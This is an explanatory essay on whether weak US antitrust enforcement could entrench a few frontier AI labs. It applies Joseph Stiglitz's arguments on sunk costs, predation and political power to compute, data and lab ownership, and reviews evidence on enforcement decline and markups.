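# Would weak antitrust enforcement entrench a few frontier AI labs? Stiglitz's argument applied to compute and data

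## Market power, concentration and entrenchment in the AI industry

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. At the end of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and a few other American and Chinese developers follow closely. Training such a model takes vast numbers of specialised chips, data centres that draw as much power as a city, and large stores of text, code and other data. Few firms can pay for all of that, so cost alone might explain why there are so few leading developers. Policy might also have reduced their number. The American economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that corporations in the United States gained lasting market power partly because courts and governments narrowed antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, and enforced it laxly from about 1980.

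Stiglitz's argument may apply to AI in two ways. Weak antitrust enforcement may explain why there are only a few frontier labs, meaning developers able to train models at or near the best capability of the day, and it may also keep the same few in place. These are separate claims, because other labs could replace today's few, and today's few could last for reasons that no antitrust agency could have changed.

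Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above the competitive level, or the wages and supplier prices it pays below that level, without losing its business. Economists often measure it by the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). If a lab charges $6 for a batch of model output that costs it $2 in electricity and chip time, its markup is 3. A high markup alone doesn't show that the lab is making large profits, because the $4 difference also has to cover what the lab spent on training the model before it sold anything.

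Concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold at one moment. If three firms each sell a third of a country's online file storage, concentration is very high. But they have almost no market power if customers can move their files in an afternoon, all three firms have spare capacity, and they match each other's price cuts until the price barely covers the cost. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that a large share may give a firm little market power because the firm raises the market price by holding back its own output, which fails if competitors produce more. An AI lab can take on a rival's customers only if it has the chips to serve them, so a chip shortage could give every lab some market power even while they all compete hard on quality.

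Entrenchment means that the same few firms stay dominant over time because rivals cannot displace them. Suppose that a market never has more than four serious contenders and that a different one leads every year. No single leader is entrenched, but the four are entrenched as a group if nobody else can ever raise the money to join them. They can then take turns leading for decades, and an outsider is as shut out as under a monopoly. If newcomers regularly replace one of the four, no firm is entrenched, even though the market still has four contenders.

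AI models look more like this second market than the first. According to the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the market for models is highly oligopolistic, yet firms stay at its frontier for only a few months. However, the OECD's "economic frontier" consists of the best model on sale at each price. A cheap and fairly good model can enter it while being much weaker than the strongest models, so turnover there is weaker evidence about which firms can train the strongest models.

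### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so in a market that scores 3,000, a firm with a 40 per cent share accounts for more than half of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, in this case about 3.3.

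The current merger guidelines, issued in December 2023 by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six equal firms scores 1,667. Equal shares give the lowest possible score for a given number of firms, so any market with five or fewer suppliers counts as highly concentrated, however fiercely they compete.

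Antitrust agencies consider both how much a merger raises the index and the level it reaches. When firms with shares *a* and *b* combine, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If the 20 and 10 per cent firms above merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new entrants would keep prices down.

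The agencies set these thresholds in 1982, loosened them in 2010, when the threshold for a highly concentrated market rose to 2,500, and returned to the old figures in 2023. If two of six equal-sized labs merged, the index would rise from 1,667 to 2,222, which triggers the presumption today but would not have done so between 2010 and 2023. The 2023 guidelines have remained in use under the Trump administration. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump had made chairman of the FTC a month earlier, told his staff that the FTC would keep using them until the agencies adopted a revision, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still treats them as the agencies' framework.

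The HHI measures concentration at a single point in time. If the four firms in the example swapped places every year, it would be 3,000 every time, just as it would if one firm had held its 40 per cent share for thirty years. It also leaves out prices. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Reiko Aoki (2026), an economist at Japan's competition authority, proposes a dashboard instead of a single number. It has separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, movement in the rankings, switching by customers, and access to strategic inputs. The weights would differ between technologies and over time. That makes the dashboard harder to use in court than a threshold of 1,800, but it shows separately things that the HHI combines.

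### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches its users through a chain of separate industries, starting with chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon, and these machines take decades to develop.

Nvidia designs most of the processors that labs use to train AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. A rival to Nvidia has to match its software as well as its hardware, because developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming system.

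Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with chips and rent them out. The industry uses "compute" to mean chips, data centres, power and cloud services together. Much of the spending on compute is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Labs without enough data centres of their own must rent, sometimes from competitors. In a statement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to the Colossus data centres of SpaceX, which develops rival models.

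No single industry supplies the data layer. Labs gather text, images and code from the web, license archives from publishers, and collect records of how people use their products. The OECD worries about exclusive deals for good data, and about a feedback loop in which a popular model attracts more users, their data improve the model, and the better model attracts even more users.

Foundation models are general-purpose systems that labs train using large amounts of compute and data. Training is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Labs sell other businesses access to their models and also build their own products on them.

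Most people encounter AI through applications such as chatbots, coding assistants, and tools for lawyers or doctors. Entry is cheaper here, and the risks to competition lie more in distribution, for instance when a phone or office suite comes with one assistant already switched on.

Some firms are vertically integrated, meaning they work at several of these stages. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine and phone operating system. OpenAI and Anthropic started by developing models and have been expanding into other stages.

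"The AI market" has no single market share. Nvidia's hold on chips is no evidence of who leads in coding assistants. Even among models, the leader depends on what is counted. A chatbot with a huge free audience may lead in users but trail in revenue. An open-weight model, which anyone may download and run within its licence, can be heavily used without producing any sales for its developer. Sales channels complicate the count further. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through other companies' cloud marketplaces, according to its prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Counting by seller would credit some of that revenue to Amazon, while counting by developer would credit all of it to Anthropic.

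According to the FTC, courts define a market by looking at what the leading firm sells and what its customers could switch to if it raised the price. A software company that pays for a coding model would not switch to an image generator, so the two belong in different markets. But it might well switch to a slightly weaker coding model at a tenth of the price, in which case the market includes more firms than the word "frontier" suggests. The OECD acknowledges that data on market shares for models are hard to find. There is no agreed HHI for frontier AI, and any figure depends on how the market is defined.

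### The frontier labs and their owners

Three labs make the strongest models sold to the public: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, also trains very large models, as do Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in other labs. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba; Moonshot AI, in which Alibaba has invested; and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

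Anthropic's ownership is the best documented, because it listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon held 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent after the listing, both in non-voting stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share. Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and TSMC bought shares in a private placement alongside the listing. Google's stake could have grown further, since it had committed up to $40 billion in new money in April, according to Fortune (2026), but a contract capped the stake at 15 per cent.

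OpenAI is still private. When it restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, held about 26 per cent. Funding since then will have diluted both stakes. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing. SpaceX, which Musk controls, went public the same month at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are long-established public companies whose founders hold most of the votes.

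There are fewer independent interests behind the labs than there are labs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its total future leases for compute and infrastructure at $417 billion.

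A stake like this slightly weakens the incentive to compete. Suppose Google wins a contract from Anthropic that would have brought either company $100 million in profit. Google gains the $100 million but loses $13.4 million through its stake in Anthropic, which still leaves it ample reason to compete. The supply contracts probably matter more, because a supplier that also sells a rival product can decide who gets scarce chips first. Anthropic lists this among its risks.

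### What US antitrust law forbids

US antitrust enforcement relies mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing between rivals is automatically illegal, while courts judge most other agreements case by case. Section 2 bars monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so. To prove monopolisation, a plaintiff must show that a firm has monopoly power and that it shut out rivals by some means other than a better product or better management. Courts typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60 per cent protected by substantial barriers to entry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025). Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", or that tend to create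 a monopoly.

Being large breaks none of these rules, so a lab could legally win 90 per cent of its market with a better model. The FTC gives the example of Microsoft, which broke the law in the 1990s when it defended its monopoly in PC operating systems by hampering computer makers that wanted to install a competing browser.

Weak merger enforcement explains little about the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew from start-ups rather than through mergers. Google did buy DeepMind in 2014, but DeepMind had almost no sales, so its market share was about zero and the formula 2*ab gives a change in concentration of about zero. The deal would have raised little concern under rules based on market shares, although the 2023 guidelines also cover the purchase of a potential rival. If lax enforcement helped create today's frontier, it more likely did so in the markets that supply the labs and through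 the contracts between those suppliers and the labs. Stiglitz criticizes more than lax enforcement, since he also thinks that the law itself became too narrow.

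## Stiglitz's argument about weak antitrust enforcement

Joseph Stiglitz shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2001 and chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers in the mid-1990s. He has written about monopoly for more than forty years, first in theoretical papers and later in lectures and policy papers for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Six premises recur in his work:

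1. Markets do not become competitive by themselves. Even a small sunk cost can protect a firm that is already in the market.
2. Technology and changes in demand create some market power without any wrongdoing, through network effects, the fixed cost of producing knowledge, and the growth of local services.
3. From about 1980 American judges and officials adopted the presumption that markets are naturally competitive, and narrowed antitrust law to match.
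4. Firms invented new barriers to entry and bought potential rivals early.
5. The market power that resulted has lasted, because rivals do not compete it away.
6. Firms turn economic power into political power, and use it to protect the rules that favour them.

Stiglitz often calls the thinking behind premise 3 neoliberalism, though his argument does not depend on the label. David Henderson, who reviewed Stiglitz's book *The Road to Freedom* for the free-market website Econlib, objects that almost none of the economists Stiglitz means call themselves neoliberals. Henderson adds that Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, whom Stiglitz singles out, both accepted some limits on monopoly.

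### Why high profits may not attract rivals

Many economists used to think that high profits don't last because they attract new firms. In the early 1980s some went further with the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a lone seller has to keep its price down to its average cost if an outsider could enter and undercut it. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, replied that the theory fails if entry involves any sunk cost, however small.

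Suppose a monopolist makes $50 million from a product, and a newcomer could make the same product just as cheaply but would have to spend $1 million on advertising first. If the newcomer enters, the two firms undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves no margin to recover the $1 million. The newcomer can foresee this, and its decision depends on the price after entry rather than the current high price. It therefore stays out, and the monopolist keeps charging the monopoly price.

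Stiglitz deliberately assumed the fiercest price competition because it seemed the most favourable case for his opponents. If the two firms tacitly colluded instead, entry would be profitable but customers would gain little. If their products differed, both could earn some profit and the deterrent to entry would weaken. AI is closer to this last case. Several developers have sunk billions into a market that already had leaders, so the simple model alone cannot explain why there are so few labs.

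In *Towards a Broader View of Competition Policy* (2017), Stiglitz describes sources of market power that would exist under any government. A phone network is worth joining only if the people you want to call are on it, so large networks draw users away from small ones (a network effect). Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reuse, so fixed and sunk costs matter more as an economy comes to depend on it. People also spend more than they used to on local services, where they choose among the few firms whose reputation they know. Stiglitz accepts that governments may be unable to remove such barriers, but wants governments to stop firms from adding to them.

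### What changed in the law

The Chicago School was a group of economists and lawyers, many of them at the University of Chicago, who held that markets are naturally competitive and that antitrust should rarely intervene. Stiglitz objects most to the presumptions that judges took from them. When a dominant firm did something that looked anticompetitive, judges increasingly presumed that the conduct had an efficient purpose and required the plaintiff to prove otherwise.

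The Chicago school's best-known legacy is the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge conduct by its effect on consumers, mostly on prices and output. Robert Bork, a Yale law professor, made the case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and the Supreme Court borrowed his reading of the Sherman Act the following year. Earlier judges had also worried about small businesses and about the political influence of big ones. Stiglitz understands why judges liked the change, since it gave them a well-defined question, but he argues that it leaves out some harms. His example is Amazon, which drove down what authors received and passed part of the saving on to readers. A court that looks only at readers sees a benefit, even if authors lose more than readers gain.

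The rules on mergers moved in the same direction. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together made 7.5 per cent of the area's grocery sales. The merger could have raised the HHI by at most about 28 points. The Department of Justice's 1968 guidelines were nearly as strict. In a market where four firms held 75 per cent or more, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4 per cent each, which adds 32 points to the HHI. Under the 1982 guidelines, which introduced the index, the department was unlikely to challenge a merger that added fewer than 50 points. The 2023 guidelines returned to the 1982 thresholds, so they left this earlier loosening in place. The loosening was not necessarily a mistake, though, since few antitrust scholars would defend the grocery decision today.

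Stiglitz objects most strongly to the law on predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a rival and then raising the price. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese firms of conspiring to do this for about twenty years. The Supreme Court found this implausible, reasoning that the conspirators would have had to accept decades of losses for monopoly profits that might never come, because higher prices would attract new competitors. After those two decades, the two biggest sellers of televisions in the United States were still American.

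In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) the Court applied this reasoning as a two-part test. A plaintiff must prove that the predator priced below cost and was likely to recoup its losses later. Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, had enough evidence that its rival Brown & Williamson had sold below cost, but it lost on recoupment. Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the market, so it could have recouped its losses only if the other cigarette makers had silently gone along with higher prices.

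An example shows why the Court thought recoupment so unlikely. A firm that loses $100 million a year for two years must later earn $200 million more than it would have earned under competition, plus interest. If new rivals arrive six months after it raises its prices, it has only six months to earn that money. A rational firm would not try, so Chicago economists concluded that apparent predation was usually ordinary price-cutting. Judges also had good reason to be careful, because a law that punished price cuts too readily would keep prices high.

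Stiglitz (2017) argues in *Inequality, Stagnation, and Market Power* that this reasoning made it almost impossible to win a predatory-pricing case. Drawing on his work on sunk costs, he answers that new rivals don't rush in when prices rise because they expect another price war, so the predator may have years to recover its losses. He adds that predation can deter entrants even when the predator has miscalculated and never recovers them. In *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, a presentation to an FTC hearing, Stiglitz (2018) cited American Airlines, which expanded its capacity to drive out a competitor and then raised fares. The Department of Justice had sued the airline over this and lost because it could not show that American had priced below cost.

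The recoupment test would also protect an AI company that sold its assistant for less than the computing cost. A rival would have to prove that competition will later be weak enough for the company to recover its losses, even though nobody yet knows how many competitors there will be.

### Microsoft and the new barriers

Stiglitz's main example of a firm inventing barriers is Microsoft in the 1990s. He discloses that he testified against the company as an expert witness in the United States, Europe, South Korea and Canada, so he is not a neutral observer. Windows ran on nearly all personal computers, which led developers to write programs for it, and those programs attracted more users. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers might one day write programs that ran in a browser on any operating system.

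Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows for free. It also suggested that rival software might not work properly with Windows and spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about competing products. Stiglitz asks how anyone could compete with a browser that costs nothing. The Brooke Group test fits poorly here. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a price of zero may not be below cost by the usual measure, and Microsoft could recoup its spending on the browser through Windows without ever charging for the browser. Unlike an extra copy of a browser, each answer from a free AI assistant uses chip time, which costs money.

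In 2000 a federal judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft. A year later an appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft illegally protected its operating-system monopoly, but threw out the break-up. Stiglitz thinks the rulings were remarkably narrow. The Department of Justice did not win its claims about Microsoft's use of fear, uncertainty and doubt, its bundling or its free browser. The department didn't appeal its loss on the free browser, and it dropped the bundling claim after the appeals court said it would have to weigh the costs and benefits of bundling. In 2002 Stiglitz and the economist Jason Furman unsuccessfully supported a stronger remedy that would have shortened the term of Microsoft's intellectual property. Stiglitz says the company's market power persisted after the courts banned the practices that helped create it.

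The history fits his argument only in part. Windows kept its lead on personal computers, but network effects might have preserved it even without the illegal conduct. Internet Explorer owed its success to bundling, but later lost its lead to Google's Chrome. Microsoft also failed to dominate internet search or phones. Stiglitz suspects that Microsoft's conduct frightened off other entrants. The lawsuit may also have kept Microsoft from treating the young Google as it had treated Netscape, and if so, even a partial legal victory did some good.

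Other firms used contracts to limit competition. Credit card companies charged shops high fees and forbade them to pass the fees on to customers who paid by card, so cardholders had no reason to choose a cheaper way to pay. When Stiglitz wrote about this in 2017, a trial court had ruled against American Express. The Supreme Court sided with the company in 2018, partly because it counted the benefits to cardholders along with the cost to shops. Stiglitz calls this "two-sided market" defence specious. He also says that dominant firms routinely buy potential competitors while they are cheap and too small to attract the antitrust agencies' attention. Google's purchase of DeepMind could be an example.

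### Whether monopoly is temporary

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that monopoly is less harmful than it looks, because firms compete to become the next monopolist. Chicago economists adopted this view, arguing that in an innovative industry a better product soon displaces the winner, and that the competition to become the monopolist speeds up innovation. If they are right, lax enforcement does little harm even where it allows a monopoly to form.

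The record of large companies gives some support to the view that dominance fades over time. Of the 50 largest companies based in the United States in 2017, only 15 had been among the 50 largest in 1967, and only 5 in 1917, according to *Competition policy*, on the sociologist Lane Kenworthy's website. But these figures compare companies by size in the whole economy. A firm can drop off the list because its industry shrank, even if it still dominates that industry. The turnover is also slow, so customers could wait decades for a dominant firm to lose its position.

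Henderson looks at the monopolies that inspired the Sherman Act. He reports that between 1880 and 1890 the output of petroleum products rose by 393 per cent and their price fell by 61 per cent, while the Standard Oil trust held about 90 per cent of refining. Following the Chicago economist Lester Telser, he concludes that the trust won its share by charging low prices. This is good evidence against the claim that monopolists always raise prices at once, but weaker evidence against Stiglitz, who expects a predatory firm to keep prices low while it takes over a market and raise them later.

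Stiglitz's theoretical answer to the Chicago economists is Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, written with the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. They found that under certain conditions a monopolist gains by developing the next product before its rivals can. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year, but would earn only $3 billion if a rival entered and earned the same. The rival would pay up to $3 billion a year for the invention it needs to enter. The monopolist would pay up to $7 billion a year, the profit it would otherwise lose, to keep the rival out, so it outspends the rival and keeps its monopoly.

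In 2017 Stiglitz wrote that this work had disproved the claim that monopolies are temporary. That goes further than the original result, which holds only "under certain conditions". *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a later paper Stiglitz co-wrote, explains those conditions. If the firm that spends more is certain to make the discovery first, a tiny lead is enough to keep a rival out permanently. If past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of making the next discovery, no firm can pull ahead, and they compete hard until one succeeds. Uncertainty also gives the incumbent less reason to hurry than the challenger, because the incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until someone makes a breakthrough, while the challenger collects nothing.

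For AI, Stiglitz's answer to Schumpeter is strong if a lab's past research, chips and users make it more likely to produce the next leading model, and weak if other labs can match each advance within months. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found in their 1980 paper that competition in the market for the existing product reduces innovation compared with monopoly, which supports his opponents. But they found that competition in research increases innovation, sometimes by more than is good for society.

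Commentators have revived the dispute for AI. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that several years of investigations and heavy investment have produced no clear sign of lasting market power. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, suggest that a little market power might be good for the industry, which is highly innovative despite having few firms. The first argument implies that regulators have no market power to remove, while the second implies that removing it would reduce funding for research.

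### Political power, and how much of the blame enforcement gets

Stiglitz's last premise is that concentrated economic power becomes political power, as the politicians who passed the Sherman Act in 1890 feared. High monopoly profits give a firm more to gain from lobbying for low taxes and weak rules, and more money to do it with. In *Are markets efficient, or do they tend towards monopoly?*, Stiglitz gives the example of large banks that lobbied Congress to amend or repeal the laws separating commercial banking from other kinds of finance.

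If Stiglitz is right, weak enforcement is partly a result of market power as well as a cause of it, which makes its separate effect hard to measure. When a country's antitrust enforcement weakens while its firms grow more powerful, either change could have caused the other.

Stiglitz has never estimated how much of the rise in market power is due to weak antitrust enforcement. *Inequality, Stagnation, and Market Power* attributes "some" of the rise to network effects and some to local services, but "much of it" to new antitrust standards and to the failure of old ones to keep up with the economy. Stiglitz (2019), *Market Concentration Is Threatening the U.S. Economy*, has a slightly different emphasis. It cites "multiple forces", including network effects and business leaders' belief that only market power brings durable profits, and says lax enforcement helped firms build barriers. Both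 accounts treat enforcement as very important, but not as the only cause.

Stiglitz's 2018 presentation gives a reason to assign technology a smaller role in rising market power. If large upfront costs were the main cause, he argued, investment should have risen as a share of the economy, but it fell. Applied to AI, the same test suggests the opposite, since Stiglitz estimates that investment in data centres and AI infrastructure made up between a third and a half of American growth in 2025. This evidence is not conclusive, because he devised the test for the whole economy rather than a single industry. Still, by his reasoning, upfront costs probably explain more of the concentration in AI than they did in airlines or cable television.

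### What Stiglitz has said about AI

Stiglitz has been more cautious about competition in AI than his general argument might suggest. In Capital Brief's *We must avoid dotcom-era policy mistakes when tackling AI, says Joseph Stiglitz*, he describes a school of thought that expects a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The interviewer presents this as one of two perspectives, and Stiglitz says it is hard to reach a firm conclusion.

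Stiglitz is firmer about policy. In an interview with his employer, Columbia Business School, he called for competition laws that limit the market power of the large AI companies. He also complained that these companies had taken intellectual property from the news media, and that newer AI companies seemed to have taken it from older ones. Copying between labs would make it harder for any leader to become entrenched.

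In March 2026, Stiglitz's worry was almost the reverse of monopoly. He told Fortune that investors were counting on AI to succeed technically and on competition to be limited, and he doubted the second assumption. With a lot of competition, he said, "profits will be driven down to zero" (Gioino, 2026, *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives*). He expects the bubble to burst. By May, Gioino was reporting Stiglitz's fear that the industry's wealth would turn economic inequality into political inequality (2026, *AI will make the 'tech bro' class even richer*).

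In December 2026, the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai asked Stiglitz about an AI oligopoly. According to Misako Hida's *スティグリッツ教授が説く2027年の課題* (2026), he answered that the market power of the big technology companies had blocked regulation of a dangerous technology in the United States. He expected self-regulation by AI developers to fail, as it had with the banks, and said that the companies buy political influence, which strengthens their dominance.

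Stiglitz's view that AI labs compete fiercely is consistent with his view that the technology giants have too much power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft made their money in search, retail, software and cloud computing, and can spend it on AI even if nobody profits from models. The competition may also not last. In his 1987 paper, a price war between firms with sunk costs can end with one of them leaving the market, after which the survivors can raise their prices. He has not applied that result to AI in these interviews, but it would connect his warning about a bubble to his warning about dominance.

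### Three predictions for frontier labs

Stiglitz's premises don't imply that weak enforcement by itself produces a few entrenched labs, or that strict enforcement would have given us many labs or at least a changing few. He thinks that sunk costs and network effects would create market power under any law. European competition law rejected many of the Chicago School's assumptions, Stiglitz notes, yet the leading labs are American and Chinese. Europe's experience is only a rough test of the claim, because Europe has also had less capital to spend on AI and its rules couldn't reach agreements that affected only Americans.

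A more modest prediction is that weak enforcement would let the industry concentrate sooner, or further. High costs push the industry towards a few firms, and a stricter agency would slow this by blocking some acquisitions and banning some exclusive contracts. This prediction is closest to what Stiglitz has written. Enforcement would matter most when a lab runs out of money, because the agencies would then decide whether a stronger rival could buy it. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash like those of the railroad age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

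Enforcement may also decide who profits without changing the number of labs. Suppose the cost of training leaves room for four. Under lax rules, a cloud company might give a lab scarce chips only in return for a large stake and the exclusive right to sell the lab's models. Under strict rules, the lab could shop around and keep more of its revenue. Either way, there would be four labs. Stiglitz would still want the agencies to act, since he told the FTC in 2018 that the technological origin of market power is no reason to do nothing, and proposed rules against discrimination between customers. An official who accepted this prediction would judge enforcement by the prices labs pay for chips and the terms on which they sell through the cloud, and would not expect a fifth lab to appear.

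## Evidence that weaker enforcement raised market power in the United States

Stiglitz's history of the American economy is right only if antitrust enforcement weakened, market power rose, and the weakening caused at least some of the rise. Enforcement almost certainly weakened, but economists still disagree about how much market power rose. Good evidence that weaker enforcement raised market power exists only for certain kinds of industry.

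### The decline in enforcement

The Department of Justice brought at least 221 cases over monopolisation, exclusionary practices and restrictions that firms impose on their suppliers or dealers from 1955 to 1979, about nine a year. From 1980 to 1997 it brought 22, little more than one a year. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) gathers these counts from earlier studies and also reports that suits against Fortune 500 companies fell from 21 a year to 6.

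The department's total caseload grew over the same period, from 52 to 77 cases a year, because it turned to criminal prosecutions, mostly of smaller firms for price fixing. Criminal cases rose from 21 a year to 61, while civil cases fell from 31 to 16.

The FTC shrank relative to the economy, from one employee for every $3 billion to $4 billion of inflation-adjusted American output before 1980 to one for every $12 billion by 2013. In 1989 Congress introduced fees for merger filings to protect the agencies from budget cuts, but within a few years it cut their ordinary funding. By the early 2000s the fees paid for all of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Private plaintiffs also sued less, filing about 1,500 federal antitrust cases a year at the peak in the 1970s and early 1980s and little more than 500 by 2010.

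Case counts can mislead, since firms that know the rules may break them less often. Some of the abandoned cases also had little value. The FTC used to bring about 19 complaints a year under the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that often protected small shops from cheaper chains, and it almost stopped after 1980. But the courts were also making other cases harder to win. The law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 cases in which federal judges had weighed a practice's harms against its benefits, and found that the plaintiff lost 221.

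The decline in enforcement began earlier than Stiglitz's date of about 1980. The economist Vivek Ghosal looked for abrupt breaks in the Justice Department's record and found that civil cases dropped in 1972, the ratio of merger cases to mergers in 1974, and cases over agreements between firms in 1981. Much of the fall came before Bork's book and the Reagan administration, though Reagan's budget cuts helped make it permanent.

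Lancieri and colleagues also asked who wanted weaker enforcement. They searched polls, presidential speeches and confirmation hearings, and found almost no elected official who had openly asked for it. Regulators and judges made nearly all the important decisions. Lancieri and colleagues suspect that big business promoted Chicago School ideas because they were useful to it, and point out that courts kept following those ideas after many economists had moved on. This evidence is circumstantial. The law professor Jonathan Baker argues instead that policy changed because economics had advanced, and that workers, farmers and small firms could organise too.

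Bush, Glick and Lozada (2025), in *Antitrust's Right Turn in the Late 1970s*, agree with Lancieri and colleagues but stress the slump in profits after 1966, when Japanese and German manufacturers caught up. They argue that American firms, especially in finance, pushed for weaker rules to recover lost income. If so, business gained political influence over antitrust while profits were low, so high market power did not trigger the decline in enforcement.

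### How economists estimate markups

Economists outside a firm cannot see its marginal cost, so they infer it from what the firm buys. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, used this approach for publicly traded companies in the United States from 1955 onwards. People who think market power has risen cite the paper's result more than any other.

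Suppose a factory sells a quantity *Q* at a price *P*. It uses an amount *V* of some input that it can adjust freely, such as raw materials, and pays *w* for each unit. One more unit of the input yields *m* extra units of output, so one extra unit of output costs *w*/*m*. That is the marginal cost, and dividing the price by it gives a markup of *Pm*/*w*, which is the same as:

markup = (*mV*/*Q*) × (*PQ*/*wV*)

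The term *mV*/*Q* is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when the factory uses 1 per cent more of the input. The term *PQ*/*wV* is the factory's sales divided by its spending on the input.

De Loecker and colleagues took sales and input costs from company accounts. For input costs, they used "cost of goods sold", which covers materials, factory wages and similar expenses, and they estimated the elasticity for each broad sector and year. A firm with $100 of sales, $70 of these costs and an elasticity of 0.85 has a markup of 0.85 × 100/70, or about 1.21.

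"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" estimates that the sales-weighted average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while average profits rose from about 1 per cent of sales to 8 per cent. The median markup did not change, so the typical American company gained no market power. The average rose because firms that already had the highest markups raised them sharply and because customers moved towards high-markup firms. That movement accounted for about two-thirds of the rise, and firms raising their own markups accounted for about a third.

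### Objections to the estimates

The cost of goods sold leaves out overheads such as marketing, head-office salaries and software. If the firm above spends $10 less on factory wages and $10 more on software written at head office, its cost of goods sold falls to $60 and its estimated markup rises to about 1.42, even though its price, total costs and profit are unchanged. If the software replaced a cost that grew with output, the firm's true markup rose too, so even a real rise in markups need not mean higher profits or prices. When the economist James Traina counted overheads as variable costs, most of the estimated rise in markups disappeared.

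Firms also differ in where they record the same expense. Some large carmakers have reported no overheads in certain years, while describing themselves as businesses with heavy fixed costs. De Loecker and colleagues assign a single markup to a whole company, even one like Alphabet, which sells search advertising, cloud computing and phones. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, doubt that such a markup is very meaningful.

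Susanto Basu and Chad Syverson asked whether the markups are compatible with the profits. A markup equals price over average cost, multiplied by average cost over marginal cost. The ratio of average to marginal cost measures returns to scale, or how much faster output grows than inputs. With profits at 1 per cent of sales and a markup of 1.21, returns to scale must be about 1.2. With profits at 8 per cent and a markup of 1.61, they must be about 1.5, so a firm that doubled all its inputs would produce about 2.8 times as much. Basu (2019) argues in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* that this is a reason to doubt the estimates, because other evidence does not suggest that returns to scale rose nearly so much. The estimates might be right for a few software companies, but they are sales-weighted averages for the whole stock market.

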